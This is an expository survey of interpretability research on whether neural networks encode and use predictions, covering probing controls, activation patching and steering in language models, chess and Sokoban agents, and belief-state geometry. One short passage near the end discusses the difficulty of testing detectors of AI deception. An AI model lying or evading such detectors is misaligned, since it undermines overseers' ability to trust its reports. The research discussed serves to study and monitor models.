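Low selectivity can also be misleading. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a decoder scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests had suggested it was unusually selective. The researchers questioned the assumption that activations cannot encode a random task. If the activations identify each word, they already contain the information a decoder needs to look up that word's random label.

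*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the length of the shortest message that could communicate all the labels to somebody who already has the activations. This length includes the information needed to describe or train the decoder, so an accurate decoder still scores badly if getting the answers takes a great deal of effort. The researchers found that with this measure they did not need to tune the decoder's power by hand.

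Another control is to repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same structure but random weights. Random weights can still preserve much of the input. If a decoder works as well on the untrained copy, its success is not evidence that the network learned to predict anything. In the account experiment, the decoder scored much lower on the untrained copy, and its scores there fell in deeper layers.

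These controls can also change which layer an evaluator should examine. The decoder in the account experiment was most accurate on the fourth layer, but tests with random labels showed that decoders for early layers were partly memorising the wording of the records. The researchers therefore used the eighteenth layer, where accuracy was lower but easier to interpret.

### Trials on which the system was wrong

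The most informative trials are those where the system expected one event but another happened. If the activations contain a real prediction, a decoder should recover the expected event from them.

Suppose the robot takes the courtyard because it expects the fire door to be shut, but the caretaker is ill and the door stays open. The evaluator has trained one decoder on the robot's activations and another on its inputs, using evenings when the robot was right. Control trials have shown that the robot takes the courtyard only when it expects a shut door. The decoders might give these results:

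| From activations | From inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | Open | The activations contain the robot's own mistaken prediction |
| Shut | Shut | The inputs suggested a shut door, so the decoder may have made the prediction itself |
| Open | Open | The decoder is using clues in the inputs that did not guide the robot |
| Open | Shut | The activations contain information about the door that did not guide the robot |

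The evaluator should look for the first pattern over many trials, since either decoder can be wrong in a single trial. A decoded error alone is weak evidence of a prediction, because the decoder attached to the ball buffer will be wrong whenever the ball hits a wall, even though the buffer makes no predictions.

A decoder may also produce a confident answer when the activations don't contain one. In the account experiment, the decoder often confused an account with two failed logins with a locked one. When the order of events mattered, it chose correctly between these two states only 50.8% of the time. The model might have counted the failures wrongly or not counted them at all.

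The researchers trained two new decoders on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases the original decoder got wrong. If the model had represented a definite but incorrect state, both new decoders should have found it. They agreed in only 34% of the cases, so the original decoder was probably guessing, even though its confidence was between 79% and 93%. The researchers concluded that the model did not store the count, but they used only linear decoders, which might have missed it.

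### The next few words

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers have tried to decode later tokens from a model's current activations. The model usually writes those tokens itself, so the decoded information is closer to a plan than to a forecast.

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, did this with the model GPT-J-6B. After the words "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New York City". Pal and colleagues asked whether its activations at the single token "in" already contained information about "York". They tried four methods:

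- A linear decoder outputs the later token directly.
- A linear decoder estimates what the model's final activations will be when it writes the later token, and the model's own output layer converts them into a token.
- The researchers copy the activations into an unrelated sentence and let GPT-J continue from there.
- They do the same with an artificial prompt that they have optimised to bring out later tokens.

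The optimised prompt worked best, recovering subsequent tokens with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of token pairs. Accuracy for the token after next was 95% when GPT-J was at least 90% confident and 26% when it was less than 30% confident.

Three problems weaken this evidence. Counts of token pairs ignore nearly all of the preceding text, so they are a poor input baseline. The best method also uses GPT-J as the decoder. Even if the transplanted activations contained only "Madison Square Garden" and "located in", GPT-J could work out "York" after the transplant, just as the uninformed robot could work out an answer once somebody asked. Pal and colleagues also supplied the tokens in between, so GPT-J already had "New" when it had to produce "York". These objections apply less to the linear decoders, but those decoders beat the baseline by a smaller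 margin.

Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token, so they did not test mistaken predictions. They also did not report results for scrambled labels or an untrained network.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found little to decode beyond the next few tokens of ordinary text. They trained linear decoders on 1,000 passages that three larger models had continued, and tested them on 200 more. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the decoders did no better in any layer than a baseline that used only token frequency. More training data might have revealed a faint signal, but the result shows that distant tokens are not generally easy to decode from a model's activations.

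Ma and Rui used ordinary text as a negative control and had the models complete rhyming couplets, a task where looking ahead helps. If the first line ends in "fright", for example, the second might end in "night". The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but decoders could read it from the activations at the break far better than they could read the eighth token ahead in ordinary text.

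These decoders may have had the same advantage as the one attached to the ball buffer. The activations at the line break may contain the word "fright", and a decoder could learn that "night" often follows. An input baseline given only the last word of the first line would test this. Ma and Rui instead compared positions in the text. Decoders did better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, and in the Gemma-3 family the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. This shows that the information is concentrated at the break, but it could still be information about the first rhyming word. Ma and Rui recognised this and also changed the activations during runs, which showed that only the largest Gemma model relied on the information at the break.

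### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole paragraphs from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, recorded at the break before each paragraph. In one method, they copied the activations into an otherwise blank prompt and let the model write. In the other, they used a linear decoder to convert the activations into a numerical summary of a paragraph, which a separate program turned into words.

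The researchers scored the results by how similar in meaning they were to the paragraph Llama actually wrote, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Source of the reconstructed paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations read by the linear decoder | 0.55 |
| The whole of the preceding text | 0.82 |

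The activations were therefore about as useful as seeing the first five tokens, and they revealed the subject better than the details. The linear decoder's paragraphs were at least in a related field 76% of the time, but only 3% shared details with some supporting facts. Copying the activations instead gave 43% and 15%.

None of these comparisons is an input baseline for the decoder. The blank prompt omits the preceding text, and the model that had all of it was free to write its own next paragraph. The original requests to Llama named the topics to cover, so a decoder could get the subject right by reading the topic from the activations and filling in the rest. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a complex decoder may infer plans that are not there. The linear decoder reduces that risk, but they did not test it with scrambled labels or an untrained network.

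Another of their experiments gives some evidence about when the information appears. They had a different model, Gemma-2-9B, write paragraphs on pairs of set topics, and copied its activations from different positions into blank prompts. The resulting text had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 for activations from before the paragraph break, 0.48 for those at the break, and 0.65 for those after it. Information about the second topic seems to have appeared in the activations mainly when the model was about to write about it. A buffer that stored everything it received would not show this increase.

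The same approach revealed little about longer plans. The researchers tried to decode an outline of Llama's whole answer from its activations at the start of the answer. The decoded outlines usually matched the general subject, but only 24% shared even basic details with the real outline.

### Events in a story

A decoder may identify the topic of a text without identifying what will happen in it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters write 500 long stories each. Another language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world of the story, or as more than one of these. In a check on 30 stories, a majority of human judges accepted 91.9% of the events.

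Jung and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the labels of later events from the model's activations at the end of each event. They used 300 of each model's stories for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing. For the input baseline, they used a separate model to turn the text so far into a list of 3,072 numbers and trained the same kind of decoder on that list. They did this both for the whole text at once and for an average over its parts. The "predictive advantage" of a decoder trained on activations is its score minus the better of the two baseline scores.

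The scores are average precision, which is high if a decoder ranks the cases in which a label applies above those in which it does not. These are the results for the next event:

| Model | Activations | Better text score | Constant guess | Predictive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.472 | 0.090 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.430 | 0.041 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.473 | 0.081 |
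| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.466 | 0.081 |

All four advantages were statistically significant. In every model, decoders also beat a constant guess for at least the next four events, but none significantly beat both text baselines beyond the next event. Four events ahead, the decoder for Gemma's activations scored 0.160 higher than a constant guess but 0.022 lower than a prediction from the text. Beating a constant guess is therefore not enough to show that a model planned that far ahead. For example, a story about two quarrelling sisters makes later changes in their relationship likely, and a decoder can learn this without any plan in the model.

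The activations' advantage for the next event depends on how good the text baseline is. A simpler baseline that used only the last three sentences beat both main baselines for three of the four models, though it still scored lower than the activations. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger text predictor might do better. They did not test scrambled labels or an untrained network.

Even if the advantage is real, the decoded content is vague. "The next event will change a relationship" leaves out who is involved and what changes. The information may also be in the activations because it helps the model write the current token, and only happens to be useful for later ones. Jung and colleagues cite a distinction between such "breadcrumbs" and "pre-caching", in which a model prepares information for later use, but decoding does not show which occurred.

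### Planning horizon and alternative routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a decoder on future outcomes. They trained a network to compress groups of activations into a small set of codes and then counted which codes appeared together. If the code for the activations before an answer helps to identify the code for a later step, the two share information. The measure is mutual information:

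I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b appear together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each appears overall. If there are two equally common codes on each side, and each code always appears with its own partner on the other side, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the codes appear together only as often as chance would produce, it is 0.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied this to small language models they had trained on different tasks. In one task, the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar. The information that the early activations shared with later steps fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In another, the models had to find a path between two points in a network of connections, and the shared information remained high for later steps. On short paths, the early activations contained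 more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, perhaps because the models worked backwards from the goal.

Some path puzzles had two correct paths and a decoy, none of which shared any intermediate points. The researchers measured how much information a model's early activations shared with the correct path it did not take and with the decoy, using only puzzles the model had solved. In a model trained in the usual way, the activations shared 7.60 times as much information with the untaken correct path as with the decoy on short paths, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The model apparently retained information about a correct path that it never wrote down. This resembles a branch that a planner considers but does not choose, so an evaluator should not read it as a prediction.

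Using mutual information avoids the risk that a decoder learns the answers itself, but activations may still share information with an outcome only because they preserve the input. The ball buffer, for example, shares much information with the ball's next position. The decoy in the path puzzles is a partial control, because storing only the list of connections would not obviously lead a model to favour the second correct path. The grammar and path-length results have no such control, and later activations may share information with earlier ones because both depend on the same prompt. The method also gives only averages over many prompts, so it can't identify what a model predicted for a particular prompt.

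### Another speaker's next word

All of these language-model results concern text that the models wrote themselves. A spoken-language model that listens to a person provides a case in which the event is outside the system. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) examines models that can listen and speak at the same time. The researchers took activations from intermediate layers while a user was talking and passed them through the model's own output layer, a technique called the logit lens. They give these examples:

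| User's current word | Decoded from activations | User's next word |
|---|---|---|
| explain | why, how, personal | their |
| their | own, pro | pros |
| pros | and | and |
| and | con, cons | cons |

The logit lens does not train a new decoder, so it cannot learn the answers from labels as the decoder for the ball buffer did. The incorrect guesses "why" and "how" are sensible continuations of "explain", as one would expect if the model had made a wrong prediction.

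But these are selected examples, and the phrase "pros and cons" is easy to complete. An evaluator would need to decode many conversations and compare the results with the predictions of an ordinary text predictor given the same words. The most useful cases would be those where the model has information the text predictor lacks, such as the speaker's tone of voice, and the speaker then says something unexpected.

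## Showing that a decoded prediction guides behaviour

A decoder can read a future event from a network's activations even if the network, like the logging robot, never uses that information. To find out whether a decoded prediction guides behaviour, an evaluator has to change the prediction during a run and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Researchers call this an intervention.

### Two ways to change a prediction

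Suppose a neural network drives the hospital robot, and a decoder indicates that the network's activations at 17:50 represent a prediction that the fire door will be shut. The robot goes through the courtyard. The evaluator also has a recording from another evening, when the robot predicted that the door would stay open and took the corridor.

In activation patching, the evaluator copies activations from one run into another. They give the robot the first evening's inputs again, pause the run at one layer, replace some of the activations with those from the same point in the other evening's computation, and let the run continue.

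In steering, the evaluator adds a direction to the activations. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation, and it often comes from the weights of a linear decoder. If h is the original list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength, the new activations are:

h′ = h + αv

The decoder in the earlier example had weights of 2 and −1, and it gave an 88% probability of a shut door from activations of 1.2 and 0.4. With v = (2, −1) and α = −0.8, the activations become −0.4 and 1.2, and the decoder's probability falls to 12%. The probability had to fall because the evaluator moved the activations along the decoder's own weights, so the evidence that the prediction guides behaviour must come from what the robot does next.

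| Behaviour after the evaluator substitutes an open door | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The robot takes the corridor and otherwise behaves normally | The decoded state guided its choice of route |
| It takes the courtyard as before | It does not use the state, or has the same information elsewhere |
| It drives erratically | The intervention has damaged the computation |
| It takes the corridor, but also puts off tasks that it normally starts at 17:50 | The intervention changed something else, such as its estimate of the time |

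Only the first result is good evidence of a working prediction. The robot's behaviour must change to suit the substituted event, and behaviour unrelated to the door must stay the same.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network without the search. The network gives every legal move a probability in a single pass, so any looking ahead has to happen inside it. It also has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time.

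Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and a smaller network could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4, which is checkmate. A decoder given the destination square of the player's first move identified the destination square of the player's second move in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of decoder did so in only 15% of puzzles when applied to an untrained copy of Leela.

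To test whether Leela used this information, the researchers made a slightly altered version of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. The change made the original solution a bad move but hardly affected the smaller network's choice, so it probably mattered mainly to a player that looked ahead. The researchers then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original position.

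The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gave to the correct first move. When they changed the square of the player's second move in layer 10, the log odds fell by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also found the largest effect in each puzzle from changing any other square, except the square of the first move. These effects averaged 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% only to 37%.

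Further interventions showed how the information travels. Leela moves information between squares using components called attention heads. One number in a head in layer 12 controls how much information goes from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting that number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero.

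Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. If the second move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the "rook heads" from carrying information out of that move's square. In the longer puzzles, where the second move still had consequences to work out, blocking the matching heads in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

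Leela's first move therefore depends on information about its second, at least in puzzles like these. Jenner and colleagues chose unusually difficult positions, many of which began with a sacrifice. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not capture the piece that had just moved. The results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that decoders could sometimes identify the square of the player's fourth move, though with low accuracy. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Changing the square of the second move in one line of play often made Leela favour the other line. Some of the moves in Leela's activations were therefore candidates rather than predictions of what it would play.

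#### The opponent's reply

Leela's second move is part of its own plan, but the opponent's reply is an event in the outside world, and the evidence that Leela uses a forecast of that reply is much weaker. Jenner and colleagues found that the reply's square was not unusually important, even when it differed from the square of the first move. They were unsure why. The replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to need much computation. Or the intervention may have made Leela overlook the opponent's best defence, in which case the first move would look no worse than before and its probability would not fall.

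Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves went to the same square. In every group where the opponent's reply had a separate square, patching that square had no significant direct effect. Decoders could still get information about the replies from Leela's activations. Cruz suggests that Leela may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square does not detect. The decoders may also have computed some replies themselves, since the puzzles often left the opponent only one sensible move.

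A better test would substitute one reply for another. The evaluator would need positions in which the opponent has two plausible replies, each of which calls for a different second move. If Leela uses its forecast of the reply, substituting the other reply should change the second move that a decoder reads from its activations. A drop in the probability of the first move would not be necessary.

#### Correct predictions that lose

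*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses a version of the logit lens to show which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an intermediate layer, but Leela finally chose a different one. Under the same selection rules, there were 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that Leela solved.

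Leela's look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Decoders could read the player's second move, and changing its square lowered the probability of the correct first move, though somewhat less than in the solved puzzles. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Yet Leela's estimate of its winning chances favoured the correct move in 97.0% of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela away from its tendency to play safe, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

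Leela's prediction of the winning line raised the probability of the correct move, but other influences outweighed it. An evaluator who saw only the final moves might have concluded that Leela had not predicted the line. Evaluators should therefore measure how an intervention changes the probability of each action, even if the final choice stays the same.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play the game without an explicit world model.

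The researchers trained linear decoders to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The smallest decoders used only the 32 activations for the square in question, yet they did far better than baseline decoders that used the board itself. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as expected if the agent was using the time to plan.

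For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the decoder's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for a direction of travel to the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives the success rates.

| What the researchers tried to change | Directions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
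|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's route | From decoders | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | From decoders | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The added directions marked only the start of the long route, so the agent still had to find the rest and solve the level itself. A high success rate therefore also shows that the intervention left most of its abilities intact.

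The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation across five sets of random directions was 37.9 percentage points. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the agent the other way. The evidence for a working plan is that the decoders' directions worked much more often than the random ones.

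The box decoders read out a predicted effect on the world, namely where a box will go. But nothing in Sokoban moves unless the agent moves it, so these forecasts all follow from the agent's own plan. Testing for a forecast that is independent of that plan would require a game in which something else moves too.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers have linked to a recognisable word or idea. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. The model normally ended its line with "like a starving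 rabbit", but when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit".

The model changed both the ending and the words that led up to it, and the line still rhymed. An evaluator would expect this if the features were part of a plan the model was using to write the line. If the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, the evaluator would not expect the earlier words to change.

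Nainani and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method for telling planning from improvising. A feature counts as part of a plan if it meets two conditions:

- It points to a later token. When the researchers pass the feature through the model's output layer, that token is among the most likely.
- Subtracting the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

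If a feature points to the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token, the model is improvising. If subtracting the feature makes the output nonsense, or if the later token was already in the prompt, the researchers classify the case as "can't say".

They gave the small model Gemma-2-2B nearly the same couplet, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have chosen its rhyme only when it got there. Both models wrote good rhymes, so the difference could be seen only through the interventions.

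On programming tasks, Gemma sometimes planned and sometimes improvised. In one task, it had to write code to sort a list of pairs by their second items, which meant writing the index "1" a few tokens later. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "1" early, Gemma closed the bracket without specifying how to sort, and the program failed its test.

Another example is less convincing. Gemma normally calculated a tetrahedral number with a formula containing a "2". Nainani and colleagues traced this plan to a feature in the first layer at the word "find", about 160 tokens before the formula. Activations there can reflect only the words up to "find", and the task probably appeared only later in the prompt. The feature may have influenced the later "2", but it is hard to see how it could have been a decision to use the formula.

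#### Where the rhyme is

Ma and Rui tested whether models used the rhyme information that decoders had found at the line break. They copied in activations from a run with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break worked 63% of the time in the best layer. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Copying the activations at the last word of the first line worked well in early layers but much less well after about layer 30, so the model seems to have moved the information to the line break by then.

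In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying activations at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, but copying those at the last word of the first line worked well throughout. Although the rhyme could be decoded at the line break, these models apparently retrieved it from that last word each time they used it.

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the copied activations may have contained only a sound to rhyme with, not a chosen word. Ma and Rui counted rhymes, which does not show whether the model had adjusted the rest of the line to suit a particular ending. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, requiring a planned word both to cause the model to write it and to shape the text before it. They found that Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

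### "A" or "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of whether a planned word shapes the text before it. A model should write "an" if it is about to write "accountant" and "a" if it is about to write "banker". Hanna and Ameisen found that in models that planned, features for words such as "accountant" caused the model to write "an".

In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this choice in three models with one to three billion parameters. They first used ordinary words such as "apple" and "banana" to find a direction that distinguishes words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. They then tested it on words with misleading spellings, such as "hour" and "university". It classified all 41 words correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in another and 49 of 50 in the third.

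They then invented words that had never appeared in training and varied only how strongly each one pointed along this direction. The models had to translate into English a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", followed by the invented word. As the researchers moved the word towards the vowel end of the direction, all three models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models must therefore have used the sound of a word they had not yet written in English.

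In ordinary text, the coming word isn't in the prompt. Kim and Lee tested for a forecast of it in three steps:

1. They trained a linear map from the activations just before the article to the model's state one token later, when it predicts the word after the article. In late layers, the actual word was among the map's five likeliest about 90% of the time, far more often than at randomly chosen places in the text.
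2. They used the map in reverse to find a direction s in the earlier activations that corresponds to the vowel-sound direction.
3. They replaced the activations' component along s with its average value in cases that called for the other article.

If μ is that average, the new activations are:

h′ = h − (h·s)s + μs

For example, if the component along s is −2 before "a" and averages 3 before "an", the intervention adds 5 along s and leaves everything at right angles to s unchanged. In the best layers, the intervention switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases.

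But the intervention may not have worked through the forecast. Kim and Lee trained the map on places where the model had correctly predicted both the article and the word after it, so the article always matched that word's sound. By the late layers, the activations probably contain the model's choice of article, which indicates whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. If the map relied on that choice, moving the activations along s could have switched the article directly.

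One control would be to replace whole words in the forecast. If the forecast is "apple", replacing it with "orange" should leave "an" in place, while replacing it with "banana" should change "an" to "a". Kim and Lee acknowledge that their method does not identify the exact computation behind the choice.

They also asked the models directly whether invented words began with a vowel or a consonant sound. Changing the same direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. Information that guides what a model writes may therefore have little effect on what it reports when asked.

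### Steering the events of a story

It is harder to test whether a decoded forecast of a whole event guides what a model writes. Jung and colleagues took the direction from a decoder that predicted whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They added this direction to OLMo's activations, or subtracted it, at every step as the model wrote, and compared 100 stories from each condition with unsteered stories.

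At a strength of 16, adding the direction raised the share of such social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. At 32, the share rose by 26 points and fell by 33. A random direction also lowered the share at these strengths, but the decoder's direction had a different effect from the random one, whether added or subtracted. Story quality fell at the highest strength. When the researchers added the direction, seven of the 100 stories contained no events, and eight had disruptive repetition.

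These results show that the direction can influence what happens in a story, but not that OLMo uses it to prepare the next event. Since Jung and colleagues applied it throughout, they may have just made OLMo write more about relationships. The proportions of other types of event changed too. The researchers acknowledge that their test does not show whether the state at the end of one event determines the next.

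The same method failed in Gemma. Decoders predicted later events best from Gemma's activations, but at high strengths, adding the direction and subtracting it both reduced social events, and much of the text became degenerate. Gemma may not use this information, or the researchers may have chosen an unsuitable layer or strength.

### Objections and controls

An intervention can push a network into states it never enters on its own, where its behaviour may reveal little about how it normally works. The story experiment is open to this objection. Jung and colleagues measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, so a strength of 16 is far outside the normal range. Kim and Lee avoided such extreme values by using averages from real cases.

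Testing random directions of the same size helps to show whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The Sokoban results suggest that evaluators should test several, because one random direction may do nothing while another changes the route in most levels.

Activation patching uses activations from real runs, but mixing activations from two runs can still put the network in an abnormal state. To check for this, the evaluator can copy activations from a different evening on which the robot also expected a shut door. The robot should still take the courtyard. If it changes its route, the copying is disturbing the network.

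An intervention can also fail because the network has a backup. If the robot stores its prediction in two places, changing one may have no effect. Ma and Rui found something similar in Gemma-3-27B when they replaced the outputs of attention heads at the line break. Replacing one head had no measurable effect, and replacing the three that attended most to the rhyme word did almost nothing. Replacing five produced the other rhyme 46% of the time. Anyone who tested the heads one at a time would have concluded that none mattered, so evaluators should change several components together before concluding that a network does not use a prediction.

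The rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B does not seem to work even as a backup. Ma and Rui changed the last word in late layers, by which time the line break probably held its own copy of the original rhyme. A backup should have preserved that rhyme, but the models adopted the new one.

Finally, a change in behaviour may come from something that accompanies the prediction, rather than from the prediction itself. If the robot expects an open door only in the early afternoon, copying activations from that period will also change its estimate of the time. The evaluator should instead copy them from an evening at 17:50 when the robot knew the caretaker was away. In Leela, the activations for a square also describe the present position, so patching the whole square could disrupt more than look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues reduce this problem by changing individual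 attention heads, which blocks a particular flow of information.

An evaluator can also check several behaviours that depend on the same prediction. A robot that now expects an open door should take the corridor, plan to arrive earlier, and scan the door again if it finds it shut. A change in the robot's estimate of the time might explain the route, but would less easily explain all three behaviours.

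## Checking the methods on systems whose predictions are known

An evaluator may decode a prediction from a system, change it, and see the system's behaviour change. But the same procedure might also give that result for a system that had predicted nothing. To find out how often this happens, the evaluator can try the procedure on systems whose predictions they already know.

### Error rates

A method's false-positive rate is how often it reports a prediction when there was none, and its false-negative rate is how often it misses a real one. Suppose engineers build some robots to predict that the fire door will be shut and others to make no prediction about it, and an evaluator tries a decoder on both. The decoder reports a prediction in 15% of the runs without one and misses 10% of the real predictions.

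The evaluator then uses the decoder on a new robot, which expects a shut door in 200 of 1,000 runs. With the same error rates, the results would be:

| | Decoder reports a prediction | Decoder reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expected a shut door | 180 | 20 |
| Robot did not | 120 | 680 |

Of the 300 predictions the decoder reports, 180 are real. A report therefore raises the probability that the robot expected a shut door from 20% to 60%, and the lack of a report lowers it to about 3%. If the robot had expected a shut door in only 10 of the 1,000 runs, the decoder would find nine of them and report about 149 predictions that did not exist, so only about 6% of its reports would be correct.

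The measured error rates are uncertain. A decoder that makes no false reports in 20 known cases could still have a false-positive rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. About 300 known cases without a false report would lower that limit to 1%.

The rates also apply only to systems similar to those in the trial, and suitable systems are hard to find. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they need to test detectors of deception. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, playing a role, or reporting a belief that the new prompt has changed. To label the example, a researcher must already know what the model believes. Networks trained on a simple random process and language models trained to accept a false fact come closer to providing known answers.

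### Networks trained on a known random process

Researchers who generate a network's training data themselves can calculate what an ideal observer would expect at every moment. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point has to work out which step comes next.

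| Digits seen so far | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 1, 1 | 100% | 0% |

After "0, 1", the next digit must be the random one, followed by a 0. After "1, 0", either the 1 or the 0 could have been the random digit, so the observer is less sure what follows. The two cases give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for the digit after it.

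Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities for the hidden steps a belief state. If η is the current list of probabilities, the list after seeing a token x is:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the process outputs x and moves from one hidden state to another. The denominator is the sum of the numbers in the numerator, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

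The researchers trained small networks to predict the next token of two such processes, then trained linear decoders to read the ideal belief states from the activations. In one process, Mess3, the belief states form a fractal pattern. A decoder trained on 20% of the inputs reproduced this pattern on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the decoder placed every point at the centre. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the network's structure alone did not produce it.

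The other process outputs two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next token. The researchers checked whether belief states that are far apart in theory were also far apart in the network, and found a match with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Differences in the next-token forecast alone gave an R² of only 0.31, so the network kept information about later tokens too. The decoder worked well only when it read all the layers together, so examining just the last layer would have produced a false negative.

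*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six ordinary language models, which had not been trained on the processes. The researchers gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes, most of them newly designed. The models' forecasts stopped improving after several thousand letters, and the researchers trained decoders on activations from the last 5,000. The best decoder for each combination of model and process had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the decoded belief state with an unrelated one made the models' forecasts much worse.

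This study also measured a kind of false positive. The researchers trained decoders to recover the beliefs of an observer that saw the same letters but assumed a different version of the process. Some overlap is unavoidable, because this observer's beliefs are related to the correct observer's. But the decoders recovered the wrong observer's beliefs notably better than that relationship could explain. A high R² therefore doesn't prove that a model represents exactly the beliefs that a decoder was trained to recover.

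For most combinations, a decoder trained on activations from a middle layer predicted the next letter more accurately than the model's own output did. An evaluator who relied on the decoder would have overestimated how accurate the output's predictions were.

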